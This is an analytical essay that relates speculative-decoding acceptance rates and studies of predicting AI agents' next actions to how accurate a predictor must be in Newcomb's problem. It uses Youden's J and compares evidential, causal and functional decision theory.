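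The rate at which two models agree on tokens doesn't generally limit how often their answers agree, in either direction. Two texts can differ only in the word that decides the answer, or differ throughout and still give the same answer. Perfect agreement is an exception. If both models decode greedily and have the same top choice at every position of the target's text, the small model would generate exactly that text on its own. A single mismatch removes this guarantee, because the small model would then be continuing a text that the target never generated, which same-prefix agreement doesn't cover.

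The two models must often reach the same answer even after their texts diverge. If each token independently had a 4.9% chance of being divergent, a 500-token text would have a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹ of containing no divergence, and Fu and colleagues' mathematics answers averaged about 5,000 tokens. If every divergence changed the answer, the models would almost never agree. Yet they evidently agreed on a fair number of answers, even if the true figure is nearer 12% than 55%. The calculation is too pessimistic because divergences cluster in harder texts. But clustering alone could explain the agreement only if many long answers contained no divergent tokens, which is hard to believe when the average is about 140 per answer.

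A crude estimate suggests that fewer than 1 divergent token in 250 makes the final answer wrong. R1-1.5B solved about a fifth as many AIME problems as R1-32B, whose outputs averaged 15,200 tokens. A constant risk of going irrecoverably wrong of about 1 in 10,000 per token would produce that ratio, and the sorting procedure labels about 1 mathematics token in 36 as divergent. The real risk is surely not constant, since some problems are far harder than others, but the estimate would have to be off by a very large factor for most divergences to make the answer wrong.

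Two models that reason differently about a math problem can easily end up at the same answer, because only one is right, several methods lead to it, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Newcomb's problem has no agreed right answer for the surrogate and agent to converge on. But it has only two options, so they will often make the same choice for unrelated reasons. We therefore can't use the AIME figures to infer whether they would agree more or less often on Newcomb's problem.

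### Rejected tokens that would have done no harm

Engineers care about harmless mismatches because every rejection slows the system down. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) showed that the standard check rejects many good tokens. They had GPT-4o write full answers to chat, arithmetic and coding prompts, then counted how many tokens Llama 3.1 405B would accept under greedy decoding before the first rejection. The average was about two, although GPT-4o is a strong model. Llama 405B also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries.

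With Llama 3.1 8B as the drafter, the same target gained an average of 6.3 tokens per check. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-4o count covers only the start of each answer, where wording varies most. Still, a model from the same family seems to predict Llama's wording better than a more capable model from another family, so general ability could be a poor basis for choosing a surrogate.

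Bachmann and colleagues then changed the check. They had noticed that when they forced Llama 405B to begin by stating that the capital of France is Berlin, it generated a continuation that called this a joke and gave the capital as Paris. The model's hidden state evidently contains information about errors in its own text. They wrote or selected 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and marked where the errors occurred in the wrong answers. They trained a very small classifier on these examples to label each drafted token as acceptable or not, based on the target's hidden state at that token. Their system keeps a token if either the classifier or the ordinary check accepts it.

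The 8B drafter's average rose from 6.3 to 19.7 tokens per check, and accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed almost the same. Evidently, most of the tokens that the ordinary check rejected would not have harmed the answer. But the classifier depends on having seen similar material in training. When Bachmann and colleagues removed the coding examples from its training data, accuracy on a coding benchmark fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The drafter alone scored 71.3%.

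The 19.7 figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the small model can predict the large one. The classifier checks whether a token is correct, and on benchmark questions a correct answer is usually also the one the target would have given. On a disputed question, the classifier can accept an answer the target would not have given. In Newcomb's problem, for example, Llama 405B might always take one box on its own, but the classifier could still accept a competent argument for taking both, because the argument contains no factual error. A drafter could therefore have a very high acceptance rate under this rule and predict the target's choice wrongly every time.

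Marking errors by hand can also exaggerate how many tokens matter. *JuDi* (2026) criticizes the usual practice, in which annotators label every token after an error as critical. In one of its examples, every token after "Portugal" in a wrong answer gets this label, although only "Portugal" and "Poland" change the answer.

AutoJudge instead tests whether a mismatch changes the final answer. As *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes it, the software starts at the earliest mismatch, puts in the drafter's token and has the target model write the rest. If the final answer is unchanged, the mismatch is unimportant and the drafter's token stays. The software then finds the mismatches in the new text and continues, so the result reflects the combined effect of all the substitutions so far. For studying decisions, this is a better test than the end-of-sentence comparison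 in *R2R*. It needs answers that a program can compare, and *SelfJudge* (2025) notes that methods of this kind have mainly helped with mathematics and code. A choice between one box and two would also work, because a program can easily tell which option the agent chose.

The target's probabilities are only a partial guide to which mismatches are harmless. Bachmann and colleagues tried accepting any of the target's five most probable tokens, and lost most of the target's advantage over the drafter. *Margins, Not Windows* (Urbán, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used the multiplicative rule described earlier, with the threshold at a fifth of the top token's probability. Across three target models with about 8 billion parameters, this kept 94% to 96% of the accuracy of exact matching. Some of the accepted tokens must therefore have turned correct answers into wrong ones, even though the target had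 assigned them fairly high probabilities.

### Guessing the verdict before the reasoning exists

In ordinary speculative decoding, the drafter predicts the target's conclusion only after the target has chosen the token at every earlier point where the two models would have differed. In Fu and colleagues' mathematics data, the models diverge on about 140 tokens per answer.

Results from Fu and colleagues' router are consistent with this. The router used the large model noticeably less often during the final reply than during the reasoning before it. They attribute this to the reply being straightforward once the reasoning is done.

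A predictor in Newcomb's problem must act before any of that text exists. Suppose an agent samples its reasoning, which favours one box in 60% of runs and both boxes in the other 40%, and always does what its reasoning favours. A drafter that has the reasoning in its prefix can guess the final choice correctly every time, but a predictor that has only the prompt, and not the random seed, can't be right more than 60% of the time.

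That limit largely disappears if the agent decodes greedily. But a surrogate would still have to make the same early choices of approach without help, and small and large models disagree most on those choices. The surrogate could use all the available time to write its own deliberation, then take the conclusion as its prediction. R1-1.5B did this on the AIME questions and matched R1-32B's answer at most 55% of the time.

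## Studies that predict an agent's next action or another model's answer

An AI agent that uses tools spends much of its time waiting for replies to its requests, such as a web page or a customer's record. Several research groups have adapted speculative decoding to reduce this wait. A predictor guesses the agent's next action while the agent is still working, and the software carries out the guessed action in advance. If the agent then chooses the same action, the result is already available. Otherwise, the software discards it.

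Predicting an agent's next action is closer than drafting tokens to what a predictor in Newcomb's problem must do. The predictor has to guess a whole action, usually before the agent has written its reasoning about that action. But it still sees everything the agent has done up to then. Its scores therefore fall between same-prefix and free-running agreement, because it can correct itself against the agent's real history after each action but not in the middle of one.

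### Chess moves, shop requests and web searches

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 55% of its next-action predictions were correct. That figure comes from chess, one of three settings in which the predictors had quite different tasks.

| Setting | Predictor | Guesses | What counts as a match | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 3 | One guess is the move played | 54.7% |
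| Online shop | GPT-5 models of three sizes and Gemini 2.5 Flash, singly or in pairs | As many as the predictor chooses | The agent needs the guessed database request | 22% to 38% |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | Same command with the same wording | Up to 46% |

The chess player was also GPT-5, at high reasoning effort. Ye and colleagues found that predictions were most accurate when the predictor was the same model as the agent, prompted to predict quickly. The 54.7% therefore measures how well GPT-5 with such a prompt predicts GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and is little evidence of how well a small model would do. It is an average over five runs of 30 steps, or at most 150 predictions, so the uncertainty is roughly 8 points either way.

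A Newcomb predictor gets one guess, not the three that the chess predictor got. If the chess predictor's first guess was right at least as often as its second or third, that first guess was right between 18% and 55% of the time.

Guessing the most common move doesn't work as a baseline, because the available moves change with the board. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so three picked at random would include the right one about 10% of the time. A fairer baseline would be the three strongest moves according to a lightweight chess program, because two good players often choose the same move without knowing anything about each other. A bigram table agrees with a translation model for a similar reason, since both follow the patterns of German. Ye and colleagues don't report a chess-program baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 54.7% reflects anything specific to GPT-5.

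The shop setting uses τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. While the customer is typing, the predictor guesses the next message and then the database requests the agent will have to make to answer it. A wrong guess may therefore come from mispredicting the customer rather than the agent. Stronger predictors did better, and so did pairs of models that pooled their guesses.

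Ye and colleagues define accuracy here as the share of guessed requests that the agent turned out to need, so a predictor can score well by guessing only the likeliest lookups. Always guessing an order lookup would probably get the kind of request right fairly often, since many customers ask about an order, but they give no score for that strategy.

In the Wikipedia setting, the predictor guessed what the encyclopedia would return, and the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used that guess to choose its next search. The 46% mostly shows how often a guessed article leads the agent to the same search as the real one. The strict matching rule probably undercounts agreement. "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" and "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list" count as different actions, although they express the same decision. Ye and colleagues say stronger models often scored lower because they phrased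 their searches in more varied ways.

They also tried estimating how likely each chess guess was to be right and pursuing only those above 50%. This saved more time than always pursuing one or two guesses, and cost less. A surrogate's mistakes therefore seem partly predictable for whole actions as well as for tokens.

### What a record of past behaviour adds

A predictor might learn an agent's habits by observing it. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the predictor, GPT-4.1-mini, three kinds of notes on earlier tasks: counts of how often one action followed another, examples from similar situations, and a list of the predictor's own recurring mistakes. Li and colleagues recorded the agents' runs once and replayed them, so every version of the predictor had to predict the same decisions.

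Only two of the study's six benchmarks directly test prediction of the agent's next action. In both, the agent was GPT-5-mini browsing websites. With one guess, the predictor was right 19.8% of the time on WebArena without notes and 23.7% with the best combination of notes. On VisualWebArena, where the tasks also involve images, the figures were 12.5% and 17.4%.

In two other benchmarks, the predictor first guessed the environment's reply and then the agent's next action. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, notes raised the predictor's score from 12.7% to 19.9% on customer service and from 20.5% to 27.5% on Wikipedia questions. The last two benchmarks test only predictions of the environment.

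A prediction counts as a match only if it gets the type of action and every detail right. For browsing and customer service, only read-only actions count, because the software may carry out an action the agent turns out not to want, which is safe when loading a page but not when cancelling an order. Li and colleagues listed the harmless action types for each benchmark and excluded the rest. This leaves out actions that commit an agent to something, such as taking a box.

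Most of the read-only actions in the browsing tasks are clicks, so a predictor that always guessed "click" would get the action type right more than half the time. But it would also have to name the right element on the page, and the software identifies elements by arbitrary numbers that change from page to page. In one recorded mistake, the predictor chose element 7 and the agent chose element 12. Always guessing the same element would almost never succeed, so 20% accuracy is much better than a constant guess would achieve.

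The same numbering makes the agent look less predictable than it is. The predictor isn't given the page the agent will click on, so it could predict the right link and still get its number wrong. Li and colleagues identify this as the main source of error in the browsing tasks.

A sample of the customer-service notes shows how much the matching rule matters. After looking up an order, the agent most often looks up the customer next (42% of the time). If that sample is typical, always guessing the most common next tool would be right about twice as often as GPT-4.1-mini's full predictions, which were right 19.9% of the time even with the notes. The two scores measure different things, because a full prediction must also include the customer's details, which the constant guess doesn't supply.

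In the browsing tasks, notes raised the predictor's score by about 3 to 5 points, and this gain showed no strong upward trend as notes accumulated. Notes helped far more in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the predictor's score rose from 16.3% to 40.0%. There the predictor guessed the environment's replies, which repeat more than the browsing agent's actions do.

The predictor was most accurate near the start of a WebArena task. It got 40% correct at the first step it predicted, and 56% with notes. Accuracy fell once the agent moved from general navigation to particular elements. Li and colleagues didn't test the first action of each task, which a predictor would have to forecast from the prompt alone.

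Successful runs were easier to predict than failed ones. Without notes, accuracy on WebArena was 24.9% when the agent completed the task and 16.9% when it didn't, and on Wikipedia questions it was 26.7% and 12.7%. On SWE-bench, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's failed runs were repetitive and very easy for a draft model to predict. Failure can evidently make an agent more predictable if it gets stuck repeating itself, or less predictable if it wanders.

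More capable predictors did not always score higher. When GPT-5.4 was the customer-service agent, the cheapest predictor, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 30.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini at 24.2% and GPT-4.1-mini at 19.9%. On Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored highest at 32.8% and GPT-5.4-nano lowest at 23.4%. Choosing a predictor by its general ability therefore looks as unreliable for actions as it did for tokens.

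Models can score much higher when predicting an agent's environment than when predicting the agent, and the two kinds of score are easy to confuse. Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, report that a 0.6-billion-parameter model exactly predicted 66.4% of tool outputs over 47,762 attempts. Those outputs were a computer's replies to commands that the agent had already chosen. Many commands return nothing. The "cat" command, which displays a file, made up 40.9% of the calls, and the model predicted its output 80.0% of the time, often because the file's contents had appeared earlier in the same run.

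### An agent that predicts its own next action

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, compared how well outside predictors and the agent itself predict the agent's next tool call. They tested two agents, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, on three sets of search questions and two kinds of customer service tasks. The predictor had one guess, which counted as correct only if the tool's name and all its arguments matched. The table gives average scores over the five benchmarks.

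| Predictor | Agent: Qwen3-4B | Agent: Qwen3.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside model, 0.6B or 0.8B | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| Outside model, 1.7B or 2B | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| The agent itself, without extra training | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| The agent itself, after supervised training | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| The agent itself, after reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 66.3% |

To test whether an agent could predict its own next tool call, Ji and colleagues gave it the task history and a stock passage of reasoning that ends with a statement that the next step is to make the call. The agent then produced a call immediately. In their formula and diagram, this happens before the agent has reasoned about the call, but their description of the main test is less clear about where they cut the text. If the formula is right, fewer than a third of an untrained agent's immediate calls exactly match the calls it makes after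 reasoning.

Some of that disagreement must come from wording and chance. Qwen3-4B predicted itself 23% of the time on average on search questions and 38% on customer service. The agent can phrase a search query in many ways, while a customer-service request often needs only an order number that is already in the conversation. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the agent would repeat its own call if it ran twice from the same point with its reasoning included, so readers can't tell how far 29% is from the best possible score.

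They also don't report how well a predictor would score by always making the same guess. In the search tasks, a predictor could get the tool's name right nearly every time by always guessing a search, but no fixed query would match more than a few of the agent's queries. Repeating a common answer therefore can't explain much of the search scores, but it could explain more of the customer service scores.

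Ji and colleagues conclude that an agent is the best ready-made predictor of itself. But their outside models were smaller than the agent, and size alone could explain most of the difference. Going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate for each doubling in size, an unrelated 4-billion-parameter model would score about 26%, compared with 29.1% for Qwen3-4B predicting itself. The same calculation for the newer agent gives about 29%, compared with 33.2%. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from only two model sizes, but it suggests that being the same model adds only three or four percentage points.

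A better test would train the outside model on the agent's behaviour, as Binder, Chua and colleagues did in *Looking Inward* (2024) with models that are now old. They trained models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first model's answers and had it make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were still more accurate.

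That result is discouraging for a predictor that has only an agent's past answers, and the form of the task is unusually close to Newcomb's problem because some of the questions offer two options. But Binder and colleagues found the advantage only on simple tasks, not on more complex ones or on questions unlike those in training, so it may not extend to a decision that follows a long deliberation. The evidence on long deliberations comes from R1-1.5B and R1-32B, which gave the same answer to at most 55% of competition problems, and nobody had trained the smaller model specifically to predict the larger one.

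Ji and colleagues got the highest scores in their table by training the agent both to complete tasks and to predict its own next call. After a short supervised stage, they alternated between rewarding the agent for one and rewarding it for the other. The main improvement they report for Qwen3-4B, from 44.1% to 61.2%, is measured from the end of the supervised stage. The final score is more than double the untrained agent's.

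This training can raise the score in two ways. The agent may become better at predicting its calls, or its calls may become easier to predict, since the same weights make the calls and predict them. The outside models in the table predicted the agent as it was before training. Testing them again on the trained agent would show how much more predictable it had become, but Ji and colleagues report no such test. Task success rose slightly, so any gain in predictability didn't come from the agent no longer attempting its tasks.

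In Newcomb's problem, other predictors would also benefit if training made the agent more predictable. If training only improved the agent's knowledge of itself, a predictor would have to ask the agent or run its weights to use that knowledge.

Much of the gain also depended on training with similar tasks. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on search questions, its accuracy at predicting itself in retail customer service rose from 39.7% to 50.1%, compared with 72.3% after training on customer-service tasks. Its success rate on the retail tasks fell from 36.4% to 29.8%.

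### Cutting the agent's reasoning short

A predictor with the agent's weights could let it reason for a while and then demand an early answer. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, use this method to speed up Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B:

1. The model reasons for 500 tokens.
2. The software makes a copy of the request, marks the reasoning as finished, and has the copy write up to 500 tokens of the answer.
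3. Meanwhile, the original continues reasoning, up to a limit of 2,000 tokens.
4. The model checks the copy's draft against the completed reasoning, using the ordinary acceptance rule for sampling.

The drafter has therefore seen exactly 500 tokens of reasoning, which is a quarter of the maximum, or a larger share when the model finishes early. Valluri and colleagues don't report average lengths, but we can estimate them from the reported timings if answer tokens take about as long to generate as reasoning tokens. The table covers two programming benchmarks. Models write whole classes of code in ClassEval and single functions in HumanEval.

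| Model and benchmark | Reasoning seen (estimate) | Opening accepted | Share of the answer (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ClassEval | 33% | 275 tokens | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HumanEval | 60% | 57 tokens | 24% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, ClassEval | 37% | 239 tokens | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HumanEval | 50% | 90 tokens | 17% |

On LongProc, a set of structured tasks with answers of roughly 2,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B accepted the first 97 tokens of an answer on average, or about 5%.

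The limit on draft length keeps these shares low. On ClassEval, the accepted opening averaged 275 tokens, and the copy could draft at most 500. If acceptances were independent, that average would correspond to a rate of about 0.997 per token, well above that of any separate drafter covered so far. But the drafter here is the target model itself, and programs often open with imports and definitions that hardly depend on the rest of the reasoning.

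The software also searches the rejected part of the draft for passages that fit later in the answer. These passages added 89 to 674 tokens on average. On ClassEval, the opening and the later passages together came to more than 500 tokens, so the answers must have used some parts of the draft more than once. The extra tokens therefore can't simply be added to the share of the answer that the draft predicted.

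None of these figures measures whether the early and final answers reached the same conclusion. But Valluri and colleagues observe that drafts become more like the final answer as the reasoning goes on, so an agent's verdict on Newcomb's problem after 500 tokens would probably help predict its final choice. It would not reflect a later change of mind, such as one following a "Wait" at token 1,500.

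### Why these scores and acceptance rates aren't comparable

The outside models that predicted an agent's action directly were right 9% to 24% of the time with one guess, while token acceptance rates are usually between 50% and 90%. This difference does not show that an agent's actions are several times harder to predict than its words.

An action consists of many tokens, and a prediction of the action is correct only if all of them match. If a tool call is 20 tokens long and each token has a 0.92 chance of matching when the earlier ones did, the whole call matches 19% of the time, about the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Ji and colleagues' test. Most of those tokens would be punctuation, fixed names and copied numbers, so even a match rate of 0.92 would be weak evidence that the small model can predict the few tokens where the agent makes a choice.

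The drafters and the action predictors also had different information. When a drafter proposes the tokens of a tool call, it has usually just read the agent's reasoning for the call, which may include a sentence naming the order to look up. The action predictors generally had to guess before the agent wrote that sentence, which makes their task harder and their scores more relevant to Newcomb's problem.

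Several other differences affect how high these scores are relative to acceptance rates. In chess, the predictor had three guesses, while a drafter usually has one at each position. Under sampling, a drafted token can pass as an acceptable draw from the target's distribution, but a predicted action had to match the agent's exactly. Li and colleagues scored only read-only actions in browsing. The highest scores for predicting an agent came from models predicting themselves, while many acceptance rates came from separate small models.

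Measuring both kinds of agreement on the same pair of models would remove some of these differences, but none of these action studies did so. Both figures exist for R1-1.5B and R1-32B, but the tokens and answers came from different sets of questions.

The action scores can't be converted into an accuracy for Newcomb's problem either. When an agent can type any search query, guessing the same query every time is almost always wrong, so 20% accuracy is impressive. Newcomb's problem has only two options, so always guessing the more common one is right at least half the time. If the agent takes one box in 90% of cases, that guess is 90% accurate, although its Youden's J is zero. A surrogate that predicts 20% of search queries correctly might predict the agent's choice of boxes far better than this constant guess, or no better.

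The closest cases to a Newcomb prediction are probably the first searches for each question in Ji and colleagues' results. No actions come before these searches, so the predictor sees only the question and the instructions. Ji and colleagues averaged the results for these first searches with those for all the later ones.

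## How accurate a predictor of a decision must be

A predictor that always makes the same guess can be right most of the time, so for Newcomb's problem a surrogate's accuracy matters less than how much its prediction varies with the agent's choice.

### The threshold for taking one box

Let h be the probability that the predictor forecasts one box when the agent takes one, and f the probability that it forecasts one box when the agent takes both. Call the large prize L and the small one S. Evidential decision theory values each option by the money the agent should expect, given that it picks that option. One box is worth hL on average, because the opaque box is full with probability h. Both boxes are worth S + fL. One box is therefore better if

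h − f > S/L.

The left side is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed for rating medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one whose forecasts are unrelated to the choice. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, J must exceed 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for agents who take one box and agents who take both, J is twice its accuracy minus 1, so the accuracy must exceed 50.05%, the figure Neal gives.

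| Large prize divided by small prize | J must exceed | Accuracy must exceed, if errors are symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |

When the large prize is a thousand times the small one, as it usually is, almost any predictor with some skill is accurate enough, because the required J is only 0.001. An observer would need a record of roughly four million choices to distinguish that J from zero, but an evidential agent doesn't need proof, because it can average over its uncertainty. If it thinks a surrogate has a 1% chance of having a J of 0.5 and otherwise has a J of zero, the average J is 0.005, five times the threshold. Acceptance rates therefore make little difference to such an agent with these prizes. When the large prize is only twice the small one, the quality of the surrogate can determine what the agent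 should do.

Nozick, however, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and thought Newcomb's problem needed a predictor almost certain to be right. Neal thinks many people would take one box at 60%, and notes that philosophers often set the accuracy at 90%.

The condition on J also applies to predictors that recognise one kind of agent better than the other. Neal considers a predictor that correctly predicts 20% of the agents who take one box and 90% of those who take both, which gives a J of 0.1. Evidential decision theory still favours taking one box, which yields $200,000 on average against $101,000 for taking both, even though the one box is empty for four out of five agents who take it alone. Neal wonders whether people who accept the theory would follow it here.

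Under causal decision theory, an agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because its choice can't change what the opaque box holds. In Sjölander's formal definitions, an evidential agent maximises the utility it expects given that it performs an act, while a causal agent maximises the utility it would expect if something outside the system set the act. J measures an association between choice and forecast, so it affects only the evidential calculation. Both definitions use the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

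### Base rates and easy tokens

Suppose 95% of agents take one box. A predictor that always says "one box" is right 95% of the time, but h and f are both 1, so J is 0. A predictor that is right for 80% of the agents who take one box and 80% of those who take two is less accurate overall, but its J is 0.6. In this population, a predictor with 95% accuracy can have any J from 0 to about 0.95, depending on which agents it gets wrong.

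Neal recounts that when the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard Newcomb's problem, he thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast that every time and be right about 90% of the time. He was wrong about what people choose, but his example shows that a predictor can be highly accurate without being able to tell one person from another.

One of Neal's worked examples shows the difference. In a population of two groups, 5% of the larger group take one box and 55% of the smaller group do, and the larger group makes up 80% of the population. A predictor that forecasts each group's majority choice is right 87% of the time, and one that forecasts "both" for everybody is right 85% of the time, but the first has a J of 0.63 and the second a J of 0. Neal prefers a predictor that is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. The first predictor can achieve this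 by randomising some of its forecasts, which lowers its accuracy to 77% and its J to 0.54.

Overall accuracy guarantees a minimum J if the base rate is known. If the predictor is wrong in a share e of cases, and a share m of agents pick the rarer option, J is at least 1 − e/m. With 5% errors and a rarer option that 20% of agents pick, J is at least 0.75. If only 5% pick it, the minimum is 0. Any predictor that is more accurate than always guessing the more common option has a positive J.

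An acceptance rate has the same weakness within a single text, because easy tokens can raise it just as the 95% of agents who one-box raise the predictor's accuracy. Suppose an agent's answer is 100 tokens long and its choice depends on one of them, "one" or "both". A drafter that gets the other 99 right and always proposes "one" has an acceptance rate of at least 0.99 whatever the agent chooses, but its J for the choice is 0.

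Averaging over only the decision tokens would help, but it wouldn't give J. Estimating J requires collecting many decisions, including some for each option, and counting the surrogate's successes separately for each. If an agent takes one box every time, f can't be estimated from those counts. The agents or the prompts would have to vary enough to produce both choices.

### When the average does not apply to the agent

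An evidential agent has to use values of h and f that fit its own case. Neal makes this a condition of a genuine Newcomb problem, in which nothing the agent knows about itself should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy once it has chosen.

An agent in an unusual category may have reason to doubt that a predictor's published accuracy applies to it. Neal considers a predictor that uses two categories and is 70% accurate overall. He calculates that a participant who knows their category contains 20% of the population, but doesn't know how people in either category tend to choose, should put the accuracy in their own case at about 63%. With one set of lopsided prior beliefs, a participant in the smaller category who took both boxes should put it at only 29%. An AI agent with private instructions or recent fine-tuning could reason the same way about a surrogate tested on the standard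 model.

A participant's ignorance can also make a useless predictor seem informative. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, based on what the majority would do, so its measured J is 0. Suppose a participant knows that the majority is 80% but not which option it favours. If they consider themselves typical, they should be 80% confident that the forecast matches their choice, whichever option they take. They would then estimate J at 0.6, and evidential reasoning would favour taking one box.

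Neal thinks this result counts against evidential reasoning. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers therefore can't make their usual claim that they end up richer. An AI agent is in much the same position as this participant if it knows a surrogate was built for its model but has never seen how other copies choose.

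### Does the forecast follow traits or the decision procedure?

Neal's argument for taking both boxes against a statistical predictor starts from the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Most decision theorists agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though smokers get cancer more often, because giving up wouldn't remove the lesion.

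Neal then imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Something in people's backgrounds influences both these records and their choices, and choosing differently would not change that background. Neal concludes that people should take both boxes for the same reason they should smoke.

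The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that someone who learns the details of their background faces a new problem. They can treat their choice as evidence about the box only until they learn those details, so it may be rational to take one box before learning them and both boxes after. The two disagree about whether evidence should guide a choice when the agent can't influence what the evidence is about.

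Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. If the predictor runs the procedure, an output of "take one box" also leads the predictor to fill the box, so the agent should take one. If the predictor uses bowling scores, which would be the same whatever the procedure recommended, the agent should take both. Either predictor could have a J of 0.6, so J alone doesn't determine what an agent following this theory should do.

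A surrogate distilled from the agent's outputs is harder to classify. The agent's weights produced the surrogate's training text and will also produce the choice, so a causal theorist can say that they are a common cause of forecast and choice, like the lesion. But the weights also contain the agent's decision procedure. If the surrogate learned from the agent's reasoning about many Newcomb-like problems, its forecast depends on that procedure, because a different procedure would have produced different training text. If the training text was all mathematics and code, the surrogate may have learned the agent's style but little about how it handles such problems, in which case its forecast would be more like one based on bowling scores.

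Changing the prizes could help distinguish these cases. An agent that reasons evidentially should switch from one box to both when S/L rises above what it believes the predictor's J to be. A surrogate that has learned this procedure should switch its forecast at about the same point, but one that has learned only that the agent takes one box will not. The two surrogates could still have nearly the same acceptance rate, because changing the prizes might alter very few tokens.

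A surrogate's accuracy can also depend on the source of its training text. Neal points out that people often choose differently in a real situation than they say they would in a hypothetical one. Neal's predictor therefore gathers data by convincing people that they are playing for real money against a predictor with a proven record. Similarly, a surrogate trained on transcripts in which an agent discusses Newcomb's problem as a puzzle could mispredict what the agent would do when the choice is real.

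Functional decision theory has no agreed rule for a surrogate that has learned only part of the agent's procedure. In their work on embedded agency, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant leave open how much an agent's control over an exact copy weakens when the copy is only an approximate model. A surrogate that follows half of the agent's argument may get the conclusion wrong, so it isn't equivalent to a full copy that turns up half the time. This is a problem for any rule that treats the resemblance as a probability c that the surrogate runs the same procedure, and takes one box if c exceeds S/L. Token agreement can't be used to estimate c either, because a surrogate can match nearly all of an argument's wording and still draw the opposite conclusion.

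### Does reliable prediction need a copy?

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argued that very accurate prediction plausibly requires a simulation. Some human actions are easy to forecast, but any memory might influence a choice between one box and two. For at least some people, a predictor would need to know almost every detail of their memories and inclinations and work out how these would interact. Neal said that anyone who claims another method would work should at least hint at what it is.

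Neal notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the problem "you-complete". The term plays on complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. It suggests that a machine able to predict your choice of boxes reliably would have to be able to predict everything else about you.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) treats whether such a machine could be built for human beings as an open scientific question. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown state exactly, and nobody knows whether predicting a brain would require that much detail. Neal points out that software avoids this difficulty because digital computers are designed to allow exact copying.

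In the August 2026 analysis, Neal still holds that nearly perfect prediction needs simulation, but now argues that a predictor can reach a useful accuracy without it. This only requires that different kinds of people choose differently, as they do in most other matters. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, far too many to sample one by one, but a statistical model that considers the attributes and the choice only in pairs needs 231 parameters.

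There is a little evidence that this could work. Neal reports that in 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small version of Newcomb's problem, after several dozen questions about a related game. They falsely told the participants that a computer program had predicted each person's choice from the earlier answers. They later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. That is a J of 0.41, probably an overestimate because they chose the rule and scored it on the same 40 people. It is hundreds of times the threshold for the usual prizes, but below the 0.5 that evidential reasoning requires when the large prize is only twice the small one.

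Using acceptance rates in this debate connects an engineering literature to a philosophical one that is mainly about people. That connection is an inference, and it only partly supports each side.

The small models' failures give some support to the view that reliably predicting a model requires something close to a copy of it. Small models tend to differ from large ones where the large one chooses an approach, and R1-1.5B matched at most 55% of R1-32B's answers to competition problems. A surrogate with different weights may therefore be unable to follow a long deliberation reliably. But these results don't show that a surrogate trained to predict its target would fail on a choice between two options.

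A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a decision can be predicted from categories, because the draft model imitates the process that produces the answer. Its success suggests only that imitation using little compute works well over short stretches of text.

Accurate prediction without a copy is more plausible for AI agents than for people, because a developer can run the same agent thousands of times on slightly different problems and train a surrogate on the results. Neal doubts that very detailed measurements of a person's brain would help without a simulation, because no earlier person would be similar enough for their choices to serve as a guide. A surrogate trained on the agent's own record doesn't have to generalise from other agents, but training it requires access to the agent or a large collection of its answers.

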